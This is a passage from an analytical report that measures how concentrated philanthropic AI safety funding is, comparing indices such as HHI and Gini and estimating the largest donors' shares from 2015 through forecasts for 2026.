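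All the funding vehicles that one person uses also count as one donor. Tallinn's money has reached AI safety groups through SFF, Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone Commons and the AI Safety Fund, and listing these separately would make funding look more dispersed than it is. Moskovitz's gifts through SFF should likewise be counted with Good Ventures' gifts, whether he paid from the foundation or from his own account.

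An endowed foundation no longer controlled by a living founder counts as the original donor. One example is the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which also backs the AI Safety Fund. Macroscopic also gets a single row, but the case for this is weaker. It has four founders and seeks no outside donations, but it doesn't publish whose wealth it spends.

Company co-founders with separate foundations count as separate donors, since each can stop giving without the others' consent. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares. Once that money reaches grantees, the rule would count up to eight donors. Yet a fall in Anthropic's share price would shrink all eight budgets at once, which is one of the risks people associate with concentrated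 funding. Anyone using the rule should therefore repeat the calculation with donors grouped by the company their wealth depends on.

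## Choosing and computing a concentration index

Once every grant has a year and an original donor, the records reduce to a list of donors and the amount each gave. A concentration index turns that list into one number, and six such indices are in common use. The largest donor affects them all in mostly similar ways, but they differ widely in how sensitive they are to small donors, and one can stay the same even when the list changes greatly.

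### Six measures

In the table, *s*₁ is the largest donor's share of all giving, *s*₂ is the second-largest donor's, and so on, each written as a fraction of 1. Σ means the sum over all donors.

| Measure | Formula | What changes it | If small donors are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest-donor share | *s*₁ | The largest donor's giving, or the total | A little too high |
| Four-donor share | *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ | The top four's combined giving, or the total | A little too high |
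| Herfindahl index (HHI) | Σ*s*² | Mostly the largest donors | Too high, by about twice the percentage |
| Effective number of donors | 1 / Σ*s*² | The same as the HHI | Too low |
| Shannon entropy | −Σ *s* ln *s* | Donors of every size | Too low |
| Gini coefficient | Average gap between two donors ÷ (2 × average gift) | Inequality among the listed donors, and the length of the list | Usually too low, sometimes by a lot |

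The four-donor share needs only five numbers, but it ignores how the four donors split that share. Naldi and Flamini (2014), in *The CR4 index and the interval estimation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, compare four firms that each hold 20% of a market with four that hold 55%, 20%, 4% and 1%. Both groups hold 80% in total. In their data on real industries, airlines flying between London and New York had a higher four-firm share than smartphone makers (60% against 57%) but probably a lower HHI.

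The HHI separates such cases because squaring gives large shares extra weight. It equals the probability that two dollars picked at random came from the same donor. Antitrust agencies use percentages instead of fractions, which multiplies the index by 10,000. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with market shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, which produce an index of 2,600, or 0.26 on the fractional scale.

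The effective number of donors is the easiest version of the index to explain. Those four firms are as concentrated as 3.8 firms of equal size, slightly fewer than four because their sizes differ. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in AI supply chains, Akimitsu (2026) credits this interpretation to a 1969 paper by Adelman. Political scientists use the same calculation to count the parties in a country.

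Entropy multiplies each share by its negative logarithm instead of squaring it, so small donors count for more. The sum is hard to interpret, but raising *e* to that power gives a second effective number of donors, which is never lower than the one based on squared shares.

### The Funder Bulletin's figures

Manifund's Bulletin has figures for eight funders that made grants in 2025 and forecasts for thirteen that expect to in 2026. These funders are grantmakers, not original donors, and some of them overlap.

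| Funder | 2025, $m | Share | Share squared | 2026, $m | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 0.5218 | 1,000 | 54.0% | 0.2916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | – | – | 250 | 13.5% | 0.0182 |
| Longview | 60 | 10.6% | 0.0112 | 200 | 10.8% | 0.0117 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 0.0038 | 64 | 3.5% | 0.0012 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 0.0028 | 100 | 5.4% | 0.0029 |
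| Astralis | no figure | – | – | 100 | 5.4% | 0.0029 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | – | – | 45 | 2.4% | 0.0006 |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 0.0007 | 40 | 2.2% | 0.0005 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 0.0003 | 20 | 1.1% | 0.0001 |
| BlueDot | 0 | – | – | 11 | 0.6% | 0.0000 |
| Global Technology Risk Foundation | no figure | – | – | 10 | 0.5% | 0.0000 |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 0.0001 | 8 | 0.4% | 0.0000 |
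| Long-Term Future Fund or its successor | 1.2 | 0.2% | 0.0000 | 4 | 0.2% | 0.0000 |
| Total | 566.2 | 100% | 0.541 | 1,852 | 100% | 0.330 |

The HHI is 0.541 for 2025 and 0.330 for 2026, which makes 1.8 and 3.0 effective funders.

Coefficient Giving's squared share makes up 96% of the 2025 HHI, so the index adds very little information beyond the funder's 72% share. With one funder at that share, the effective number of funders can't exceed 1/0.722², or 1.9, however many small funders join. The index is more useful when there are several large funders. For example, the other seven funders in 2025, taken by themselves, have an HHI of 0.25, equivalent to about four equal funders.

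Nearly all of the index's fall from 0.54 to 0.33 comes from new rows. For the eight funders with figures in both years, the index falls only from 0.54 to 0.51. Adding the OpenAI Foundation lowers it to 0.39, and adding the other four new rows lowers it to 0.33. Astralis made grants before 2026, but its 2025 cell is blank because nobody has published a figure for that year.

Crediting the 2026 money to its original donors could raise or lower the HHI, depending on who supplied Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. If it all came from Good Ventures, adding Moskovitz's gifts through other programmes and removing the known overlaps would give an HHI of about 0.36, or 2.8 effective donors. If many small donors supplied a fifth of the $1 billion, the HHI would be about 0.25, or 4.1 effective donors.

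### Why the Gini coefficient is the wrong tool

Suppose a researcher discovers 100 people who each gave $10,000 to AI safety in 2025. Together they gave $1 million, less than 0.2% of the total. The table shows how adding them to the list changes each measure, alongside the 2026 forecast.

| Measure | 2025 | 2025 with 100 more small donors | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 72% | 72% | 54% |
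| Four largest | 94% | 94% | 84% |
| HHI | 0.541 | 0.539 | 0.330 |
| Effective number | 1.85 | 1.86 | 3.03 |
| Entropy | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.59 |
| Effective number from entropy | 2.80 | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Gini | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

Adding 100 tiny donors raises the Gini from 0.71 to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, although the money becomes very slightly less concentrated. The Gini is then almost the same in 2025 and 2026, even though the largest share falls by 18 percentage points. This happens because the Gini compares every donor on the list with every other donor, and the 100 new ones are all very unequal to Coefficient Giving. A field with only one donor also has a Gini of 0, the same as a field with a thousand equal donors.

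*Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an analysis of a decentralised AI network, calculates both the Gini, which it defines as a measure of inequality, and the HHI, which it defines as a measure of market concentration. There is no natural complete list of AI safety donors. Someone who gives $20 to the Long-Term Future Fund is a donor, but whether they appear in the data depends on how the fund keeps its records.

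The Gini suits research funding better, because the question there is usually how evenly money reaches a known group of recipients. *Funding shapes the anatomy of scientific research* (2015) uses it to show that grant funding became more unequal over three decades, with about half of the money going to the top 8% of lead researchers. *Collaboration, Integration, and Thematic Exploration in European Framework Programmes* (2026) finds a Gini of 0.700 for the number of projects per region in Horizon 2020, an EU research programme, across 32 countries. The result still depends on who is included. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) cites an earlier finding that between 20% and 45% of Québec's researchers, depending on the discipline, had no external funding from 1999 to 2006. Leaving them out would make funding look much more equal.

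According to the same paper, six research councils supplied 70.5% of external research funding in Québec. This six-donor share is closer to the question about AI safety donors because it measures concentration among funders. Foreign aid researchers often subtract the HHI of donors' shares from 1 and call the result donor fragmentation. Studies of charities' finances apply the HHI to the income of a single organisation.

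For AI safety, the largest-donor share is the best headline figure, with the HHI or the effective number beside it to show whether the other donors are large or small. Entropy is a reasonable addition if the records of small donors are good, because small donors affect it more than they affect the HHI. The Long-Term Future Fund's 0.2% share accounts for more than 1% of the entropy in 2025 but less than 0.001% of the HHI.

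The HHI does depend on the total, though. If many tiny donors gave 5% of the money and the data include none of them, the measured largest-donor share is about 5% too high and the measured HHI about 11% too high. Missing $30 million is therefore a problem, even though missing a hundred donors may be harmless.

### Treating two donors as one

Whether a married couple or two linked foundations count as one donor affects the HHI in a simple way. If their shares are *a* and *b*, they contribute *a*² + *b*² as separate donors and (*a* + *b*)² as one. Since

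(*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*,

combining them raises the index by 2*ab*. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* uses this rule for company mergers. A firm with 20% of a market that merges with one that has 5% adds 2 × 20 × 5, or 200 points on the 10,000-point scale.

The rule shows which doubtful cases are worth investigating. Treating Longview and Macroscopic as one funder in 2025 would raise the HHI by only 0.011. If Longview's unnamed clients were Moskovitz and Tuna, and all of Coefficient Giving's money were theirs too, the index would rise by 0.153, to 0.69. This second case is very unlikely, but it shows that a link to the largest donor matters much more than a link between two others.

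Splitting a donor has the opposite effect. If a fifth of Coefficient Giving's $409 million came from a single outside donor, the HHI would fall from 0.54 to 0.37, or to 0.35 if that fifth came from many small donors. The effective number of donors would rise from 1.8 to 2.7 or 2.8, even though the money went to the same recipients.

Treating equal donors as a single donor multiplies their contribution to the index by the number of donors. If Anthropic's seven co-founders gave equal amounts, grouping them by company would multiply their contribution by seven.

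### Why antitrust thresholds do not apply

An HHI of 0.541 is 5,408 on the antitrust scale. Under the 2023 US Merger Guidelines, written by the FTC and the Department of Justice, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the agencies presume that a merger adding more than 100 points to such a market is harmful. The FTC has confirmed that the guidelines remain in effect. However, it would be a mistake to report that AI safety philanthropy is three times over the limit.

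The thresholds are policy choices, and the agencies have changed them. The 2010 guidelines set them at an index of 2,500 points and an increase of 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2023 guidelines returned to the 1982 thresholds, which the Department of Justice says better reflect the law and the risks to competition. As a result, a market at 2,000 points was "highly concentrated" under the US guidelines in 2009, was not in 2015, and is again now. The European Commission is unlikely to have concerns about a merger that adds fewer than 150 points in a market above 2,000.

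The more important problem is that agencies use the thresholds to predict whether a merger will weaken competition between sellers and leave customers worse off, and donors don't sell grants. If Coefficient Giving had doubled its 2025 giving while everyone else gave the same, the index would have risen from about 5,400 to 7,100, even though no grantee would have received less. Depending on one donor has risks, but agencies didn't base the 1,800 threshold on them.

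Another difference is that antitrust lawyers define a market by what a customer could substitute, while "AI safety funding" groups grants by purpose. A policy think tank that loses a grant from Coefficient Giving can't simply replace it with one from Schmidt Sciences, which funds academic science. Akimitsu reports that even for companies, economists warn against inferring market power directly from a concentration figure, because an efficient firm can win a large share without harming anyone.

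### Bounds when some of the money is unknown

Sometimes a researcher knows the total and the largest donors' shares but not how the rest divides. Naldi and Flamini give exact limits for this case. The HHI is lowest if the remainder came from countless tiny donors, who add nothing to the sum of the squares. It is highest if the remainder came from donors as large as the fourth-largest, since no unlisted donor can be larger than that. If *R* is the remainder and *Q* is the number of whole times that *s*₄ fits into it, the index lies between

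*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + *s*₄²

and that sum plus

*Qs*₄² + (*R* − *Qs*₄)².

For the Bulletin's 2025 figures, the fourth share is 5.3% and the remainder is 5.7%, so *Q* is 1. The index lies between 0.540 and 0.542, so the four largest shares and the total would have been enough to estimate it closely. *Concentration in the mobile operating systems market* (2016) uses bounds in the same way, because it has market shares for only the most widespread systems.

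The harder case, and the usual one in AI safety, is money that is missing from the total itself. Let *T* be the recorded total, *L* the largest donor's recorded giving, *K* the sum of every donor's squared giving in dollars, and *M* the missing amount. The index is then at least

*K* / (*T* + *M*)²,

which assumes that the missing money came from many tiny donors, and at most

(*K* − *L*² + (*L* + *M*)²) / (*T* + *M*)²,

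which assumes that all of it came from the largest donor. A missing $50 million in 2025 gives limits of 0.46 and 0.57, or between 2.2 and 1.8 effective funders.

Most of that range disappears if the researcher can establish that none of the missing money came from Coefficient Giving. The upper limit then falls to 0.48, the value if Longview gave all of it. So asking the largest donor for a complete total may be more useful than searching for another twenty small donors.

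The Bulletin's 2025 column omits the Future of Life Institute's $7.1 million and any funding from Astralis, which Manifund reports deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If $30 million of that fell in 2025, adding both funders lowers Coefficient Giving's share from 72% to 68% and the HHI from 0.54 to 0.48.

Other methods suit less common problems. Nauenberg, Basu and Chand (1997), in *Hirschman-Herfindahl index determination under incomplete information*, derive a formula that estimates the unattributed part of the index instead of bounding it. Bounds are safer here, because donors who avoid publicity may well be larger than those on record. *Bounds on inequality with incomplete data* (2025) shows how to bound the Gini and similar measures when each amount is known only to within a range. This would suit Jan Beckers's multi-year promise, though his fund is too small for the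 range to affect the HHI much.

### Reporting a range

Bounds account for missing money, but the index also depends on which grants count, how they are dated and which donor each is credited to. The simplest way to show the effect of these choices is to calculate the index for every reasonable combination. The table does this for 2025, with two options for each choice.

The narrow rows cover only technical work, and count half of the other funders' AI money as technical, except for Schmidt Sciences, where they count all of it. The spread rows use the average of Coefficient Giving's 2024 and 2025 commitments. The Good Ventures rows assume that many small donors supplied a fifth of Coefficient Giving's money.

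| Scope | Dating | Largest donor | Share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Approval | Coefficient Giving | 69% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Middle | Approval | Good Ventures | 55% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Middle | Spread | Coefficient Giving | 62% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Middle | Spread | Good Ventures | 50% | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| Narrow | Approval | Coefficient Giving | 65% | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Narrow | Approval | Good Ventures | 52% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
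| Narrow | Spread | Coefficient Giving | 55% | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Narrow | Spread | Good Ventures | 44% | 0.24 | 4.2 |

Compared with the first row, changing the scope lowers the largest share by 4 percentage points, changing the dating lowers it by 7, and crediting Good Ventures instead of Coefficient Giving lowers it by 14. Attribution is therefore the most important choice to improve.

A narrower scope can make the largest donor less dominant, even though it leaves out money. *Market Definition* (2024) shows that narrowing the scope makes the largest firm more dominant only when the excluded firms are small enough. If three firms have 98%, 1% and 1% of a market, the HHI is about 9,600, and removing the largest leaves two equal firms and an index of 5,000. The effect is milder here, where the narrow scope reduces Coefficient Giving's share because it removes 55% of its money but only 47% of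 everyone else's. The 47% figure depends on the assumption that half of the others' money was technical, so the 4-point effect could easily have the opposite sign.

The eight results are not equally plausible, and the range from 44% to 69% isn't a confidence interval. The spread rows are probably too low because they spread only Coefficient Giving's grants. If all grants were spread, the figure for the middle scope and Good Ventures would probably be between 50% and 55%, assuming a fifth is the right estimate for outside donors.

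A published estimate could then read: "Good Ventures supplied about 55% of philanthropic AI safety funding in 2025, counting technical work, security, policy and field-building by date of approval. Other reasonable choices give 44% to 69%." The eight rows should appear beside it so readers who prefer another definition can find the matching figure.

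## How concentration changed from 2015 to 2026

In most years with enough data, one donor supplied more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding. Since 2017 that donor has usually been Good Ventures, giving through Open Philanthropy. The evidence doesn't show a steady rise or fall in the largest donor's share, but a few single gifts and grants moved it by 20 percentage points or more. The records for 2025 are good enough to calculate this share in eight ways. Figures for earlier years come from a handful of estimates that use different definitions, and figures for 2026 come mostly from forecasts.

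### The yearly series

The oldest figures come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which first appeared on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog. They cover the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from AI, so they measure recipients' spending rather than donations. Spending was $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and was forecast to reach $10.5 million in 2017.

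These totals include the cost of safety researchers at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI, estimated at roughly $300,000 each. The table below excludes this company spending, which was about $0.7 million in 2015, $1.6 million in 2016 and $2.1 million in the 2017 forecast. McAleese traces the figure of $9 million for 2017 to the same study. If other writers got it there too, they are quoting a forecast that includes company spending, not a record of donations.

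80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimates that $40 million went to reducing risks from AI in 2019. It averages Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, because they were large and irregular, and uses a guess of $30 million a year for all other donors to long-term causes and community-building. McAleese's grant data are the main source for 2021 to 2024. He gives yearly amounts for 2023 and 2024, but the figures below for 2021 and 2022 are calculated from his totals for longer periods.

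The shares in the table are all calculated from the amounts in these sources, because none of them gives the largest donor's share for a single year. Up to 2024, the table uses Open Philanthropy as a proxy for Good Ventures, because the public grant lists mostly left out Open Philanthropy's other donors.

| Year | Philanthropic total | Largest donor and share | Next funders | Source | Confidence |
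|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.6 million spent | Elon Musk, about 80% by date of gift | Unknown | AI Impacts, McAleese | Low |
| 2016 | $5.0 million spent | Probably Musk, at most 47% | Unknown | AI Impacts | Low |
| 2017 | $18.4 million, partly forecast | Open Philanthropy, at least 54% | Musk, through earlier grants | AI Impacts, plus the OpenAI grant | Low |
| *Break* | *Recipients' spending above, funders' grants below* | | | | |
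| 2018 | No separate estimate | Probably Open Philanthropy | Unknown | – | – |
| 2019 | $40 million | Open Philanthropy, about 75% | Many smaller donors | 80,000 Hours | Low |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Probably Open Philanthropy | Jaan Tallinn | Toby Ord, quoted by McAleese | Very low |
| 2021 | About $72 million, or $737 million with Buterin's largest gift | Open Philanthropy, 64%, or Vitalik Buterin, 91% | An anonymous donor, Tallinn | McAleese | Very low |
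| 2022 | About $112 million | Open Philanthropy, about 55% | FTX Future Fund, 29%; Tallinn, 11% | McAleese, Barnes | Low |
| 2023 | $80 million | Open Philanthropy, 57% | Tallinn, 37% | McAleese | Medium |
| 2024 | $91–105 million | Open Philanthropy, 61–70% | Tallinn, 14–26% | McAleese, Manifund | Medium |
| *Break* | *Public grant lists above, funders' own broader totals below* | | | | |
| 2024 | $240–267 million | Coefficient Giving, 63–70% | Longview, Tallinn | Coefficient Giving, Manifund | Low |
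| 2025 | $507 million | Good Ventures, about 55% (Coefficient Giving, 69%) | Longview, 12% | Coefficient Giving, Manifund | Medium |
| *Break* | *Completed years above, forecasts below* | | | | |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | Good Ventures, 46–57% (Coefficient Giving, 54%) | OpenAI Foundation, 13%; Longview, 11% | Manifund | Low |

The year 2024 appears twice to show how much the total depends on the definition used: it more than doubles from the first row to the second. The first row uses McAleese's count of $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy. The second uses the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reported for technical safety, security and field-building, and adds Longview, which McAleese left out.

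Longview directed less than $30 million in 2024, since Manifund reports that its $60 million for 2025 was more than twice the previous year's amount. No 2024 figures exist for Macroscopic, the Tactical Opportunities Fund or Schmidt Sciences. If all three are left out, Coefficient Giving's 2024 share is 70%. If each is assumed to have given half of its 2025 amount, the share falls to 63%.

Figures from either side of a break can't be safely compared. Much of the apparent sharp rise in concentration from the 57% for 2023 to Coefficient Giving's 69% for 2025 could come from the wider definition.

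### Musk, and then Open Philanthropy

In 2015, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. This was about three times what the whole field, including companies, spent that year. If other donors paid for all of the $2.6 million spent outside companies, Musk supplied about 80% of the money given in 2015.

But hardly any of it reached researchers that year. AI Impacts assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their grants in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, partly because money takes months to pass through university offices. Musk's share of 2015 funding was close to zero if money is counted when it was spent.

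FLI's grants paid for about $1.8 million of work in 2016, or 37% of non-company spending. A strategy research centre at Oxford spent another $0.5 million that FLI had passed on from Musk and Open Philanthropy. The 47% in the table counts both amounts entirely as Musk's money, so it is an upper limit. FLI's grants also funded most of the small academic projects that helped the field grow from two main organisations in 2014 to more than 50 with AI safety programmes in 2016.

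Open Philanthropy became the largest donor in 2017 with one grant, $30 million to OpenAI over three years. AI Impacts forecast $8.4 million in non-company spending for 2017. Adding one year of the grant, $10 million, to that forecast gives Open Philanthropy 54% of the total. Counting the whole grant in 2017 raises its share to 78%. Both shares are minimums, because Open Philanthropy also funded some of the organisations in the forecast.

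It's debatable how much of this grant was AI safety funding. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy made the grant to reduce risks from AI, so all of it counts under the purpose test. But OpenAI also built AI systems. AI Impacts estimated that OpenAI had at most 1.5 full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016. At $300,000 per researcher, that comes to at most $450,000 a year. A coder who counted only the cost of OpenAI's safety work would include less than a twentieth of the yearly payment and could reach a very different share for 2017.

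The grant also affects the estimate for 2019. It adds $10 million a year to a three-year average of Open Philanthropy's grants, so it may account for a quarter of the $40 million that 80,000 Hours estimates for AI. Donors besides Open Philanthropy gave $30 million a year to several causes, which received about $120 million in all. If AI received a proportional share of that $30 million, other donors gave it $10 million and Open Philanthropy provided 75% of its funding. If AI received half of the $30 million, Open Philanthropy's share was 63%.

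The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made its first grants in 2019, but Tallinn did not become a second large donor through it until about 2023. SFF has organised about $216 million in gifts to date, and subtracting its yearly totals for 2023 to 2026 leaves about $43 million for 2019 to 2022 across all causes. It then gave $33 million in 2023 alone. McAleese puts its AI safety giving at $53 million since 2019, of which $30 million came in 2023, so at most $23 million came earlier.

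### Buterin's gift of 2021

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665 million, nearly twice the $336 million that McAleese counts for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2017. McAleese leaves the gift out of his chart of yearly funding, though he includes $25 million in cryptocurrency for FLI, which may be part of it.

Including Buterin's gift makes him, rather than Open Philanthropy, the largest donor of 2021, whatever Open Philanthropy's exact figure for that year. Open Philanthropy gave $46 million in 2023 and at least $62 million in 2022, which leaves at most $228 million of its $336 million total for the five years before 2022. Even if it had given all of that in 2021, Buterin would have given almost three times as much.

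A more realistic calculation uses Open Philanthropy's average for those five years, at most $46 million, and about $6 million for SFF. MIRI also received $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4 million from Buterin. Each donor's share then depends on how much of the FLI gift is counted in 2021. A commenter on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* guessed that FLI could get about $300 million for the cryptocurrency and distribute it over ten years.

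| Amount of the FLI gift counted in 2021 | Buterin's share | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 64% |
| $665 million, the recorded value | 91% | 6% |
| $300 million, the guess at what it would sell for | 82% | 12% |
| $30 million, a tenth of that guess | 33% | 45% |

The comparison in the last row is close. If McAleese's $336 million figure also covers 2024, Open Philanthropy's earlier average falls to about $33 million a year, and Buterin narrowly passes it even if we count only $30 million of the gift.

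Spreading Buterin's gift over several years is the most sensible treatment, because FLI received far more than it could use at once. McAleese estimated FLI's grants at $5 million in 2024, and Manifund reports $7.08 million for 2025, together under 2% of the $665 million gift. These grants understate FLI's use of the gift, because it also spends money on its own programmes. Still, Buterin's 91% share in 2021 reflects FLI's balance sheet more than support for AI safety work that year.

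Including the $665 million also changes donors' shares over the whole record. Without it, McAleese's totals for Open Philanthropy, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, plus the two gifts to MIRI, add up to about $451 million. Open Philanthropy gave 75% of that, which fits the "well over 50%" that 80,000 Hours reports for the years through 2024. With the $665 million included, Open Philanthropy's share falls to 30%, and Buterin, with 60%, becomes the largest donor in the field's history up to then.

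### FTX's arrival and collapse

The FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began in February 2022. It had given about $20 million to AI safety by June and about $32 million by August. Its larger grants included $5 million to Ought for Elicit, a research assistant, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell for alignment theory. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund closed.

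McAleese stopped counting at the start of August because many recipients of later grants had to return the money. He warns that even $32 million may be too high if the fund never completed some of its earlier grants.

Open Philanthropy's share for 2022 has to be estimated from several sources. Barnes counted $62.1 million in technical grants from Open Philanthropy, excluding evaluations. SFF gave roughly $18 million across all causes, or about $12 million to AI if two-thirds of it went there. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $6 million to AI, judging by its payout rate at the time. With the $32 million that FTX's fund promised, the total is $112 million, and Open Philanthropy's share is 55%. The share was 65% if FTX's fund paid only half of what it promised, and would have been 78% without FTX.

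These figures probably understate Open Philanthropy's share somewhat, since they leave out its policy and evaluation grants. The estimate of FTX's effect on that share is more reliable than the estimate of the share itself. For about six months, FTX, a new donor, lowered Open Philanthropy's share by more than 20 percentage points.

The largest donor's share changed little in 2023, even though the field went from three large donors to two. It was 57%, or 60% after tracing Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy gave less to AI safety in 2023 than Barnes's partial count shows for 2022, and Tallinn gave more. Total funding fell from about $112 million to $80 million.

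The rise from 2023 to 2024 is less certain than it may appear from the table. Open Philanthropy's share of philanthropic funding is 70% using McAleese's figure for SFF, but 61% using two-thirds of the larger total on SFF's own chart. The lower estimate is only a few points above the 2023 share.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

Good Ventures' decision in mid-2024 to stop funding some areas greatly affected the groups concerned but barely changed the aggregate measure of concentration, because those areas were a small part of its giving and several were unrelated to AI. Meanwhile, by McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving rose from $46 million to $63.6 million.

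Each $1 million of Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding that another donor took over would have lowered Open Philanthropy's share by about one percentage point. If nobody had replaced that money, the share would have fallen by only about a third of a point, because total funding would have shrunk too. A falling share could therefore mean either that new donors had replaced Good Ventures or that a group had lost its funding.

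The withdrawal mattered more within particular fields. A research area that had relied on Good Ventures could lose its dominant donor, or have it replaced by another, without any visible change in the yearly series. Good Ventures partly reversed its 2024 exit in October 2025, when it became willing to consider work on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects.

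### Fast growth with a steady share

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

This growth hasn't clearly made funding more concentrated. Coefficient Giving's commitments rose 109% from 2024 to 2025, but its share of funding was 63–70% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. Longview also more than doubled its AI safety giving. The 2024 estimate is too rough to rule out a rise of several percentage points in Coefficient Giving's share.

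Coefficient Giving says it is growing so quickly because its staff think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they used to expect, and because they expect a lot of new philanthropic money. They want organisations to hire and expand before that money arrives, because money now is worth more to a growing organisation than the same amount in two years. If they are right, some of Coefficient Giving's high share in 2025 and 2026 is temporary, and its grants are preparing organisations to use money from other donors.

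### Who is new in 2026

Manifund forecasts that annual funding from funders other than Coefficient Giving will grow from about $157 million in 2025 to $852 million in 2026. This is an increase of $695 million, compared with an increase of $591 million for Coefficient Giving.

| Funder | Forecast increase, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $140 million |
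| Astralis Foundation | $100 million (no 2025 figure) |
| Macroscopic | $70 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $25 million |
| Five others together | $36 million |

Only part of this comes from new donors. SFF nearly doubled in size, but the increase came from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Good Ventures. Tallinn's part of the main round is almost the same size as the whole 2025 round, so SFF's growth added almost nothing to the money available from outside Moskovitz's fortune. Much of the money in Lightcone Commons also comes from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

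Astralis, which has at least a dozen donors, is a better example of a new source and aims to make $100 million in grants in 2027. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the largest addition but also among the least certain, because the foundation has not yet published its AI resilience grants.

Manifund has already revised several of these forecasts. Its summer 2026 version put Longview at $350 million, SFF at $30 million and Lightcone Commons at $20 million, and had no row for Astralis. Manifund based the Longview figure on a counter on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million to $266 million in half a year, and doubled that increase to cover the full year. By November, Manifund was instead using the $200 million target in Longview's hiring materials.

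These revisions largely cancelled out. Coefficient Giving's share was 56% in the summer version and 54% in November, even though the second-largest funder changed from Longview to the OpenAI Foundation. If Longview gives $350 million after all and nothing else changes, Coefficient Giving's share will fall to 50%.

### Promised money

Far larger sums could arrive later. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). By late September, the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, about 0.15% of the stake's value.

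Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their equity, and that 80% was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KQED. Less than a month earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had valued all of the founders' stock at about $99 billion, using the latest private price. The value of the pledge rose by more than $30 billion while the percentage pledged stayed the same.

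It could lose that money just as easily. Anthropic describes the pledge in its filing as voluntary and revocable, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the share price limits the size of all the promised giving. The yearly totals exclude pledges, so they don't yet include the $112 billion.

Anthropic itself plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the same valuation, into a Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) said that the plan needed stockholders' approval and that the board may add another 2% of shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or whom it would support. The fund is a limited liability company, so it may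 never have to publish a list of its gifts.

The fund and earlier pledges together cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares. The fund accounts for 5% and the founders' pledge for about 7.5%. The remaining 7.5%, worth about $112 billion, presumably comes from employees' gifts and the company's matching gifts. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

Employer matching will make the original donor harder to define. Anthropic matched gifts by early employees at up to three to one, in shares. If an employee gives $1 million and the company adds $3 million, the employee chose the cause but the company supplied three-quarters of the total. Many employees may also give through donor-advised funds, so a researcher could easily credit all $4 million to the employee or to the sponsoring charity.

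Some of Anthropic's new wealth may belong to the largest existing donors, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested early in the company, and KQED reports that the couple moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025. Giving to AI safety from that stake would increase their share of the funding, although a count that groups donations by the company behind the wealth might put it with the Anthropic founders' giving.

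Very little of the promised money is reserved for AI safety. Anthropic says its AI safety research will stay inside the company, and the only use of the fund it describes in detail is helping workers displaced by AI. The founders pledged a percentage but did not name a cause. Nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare are preparing to ask for some of the money, and at least one founder plans to give to a US savings programme for children.

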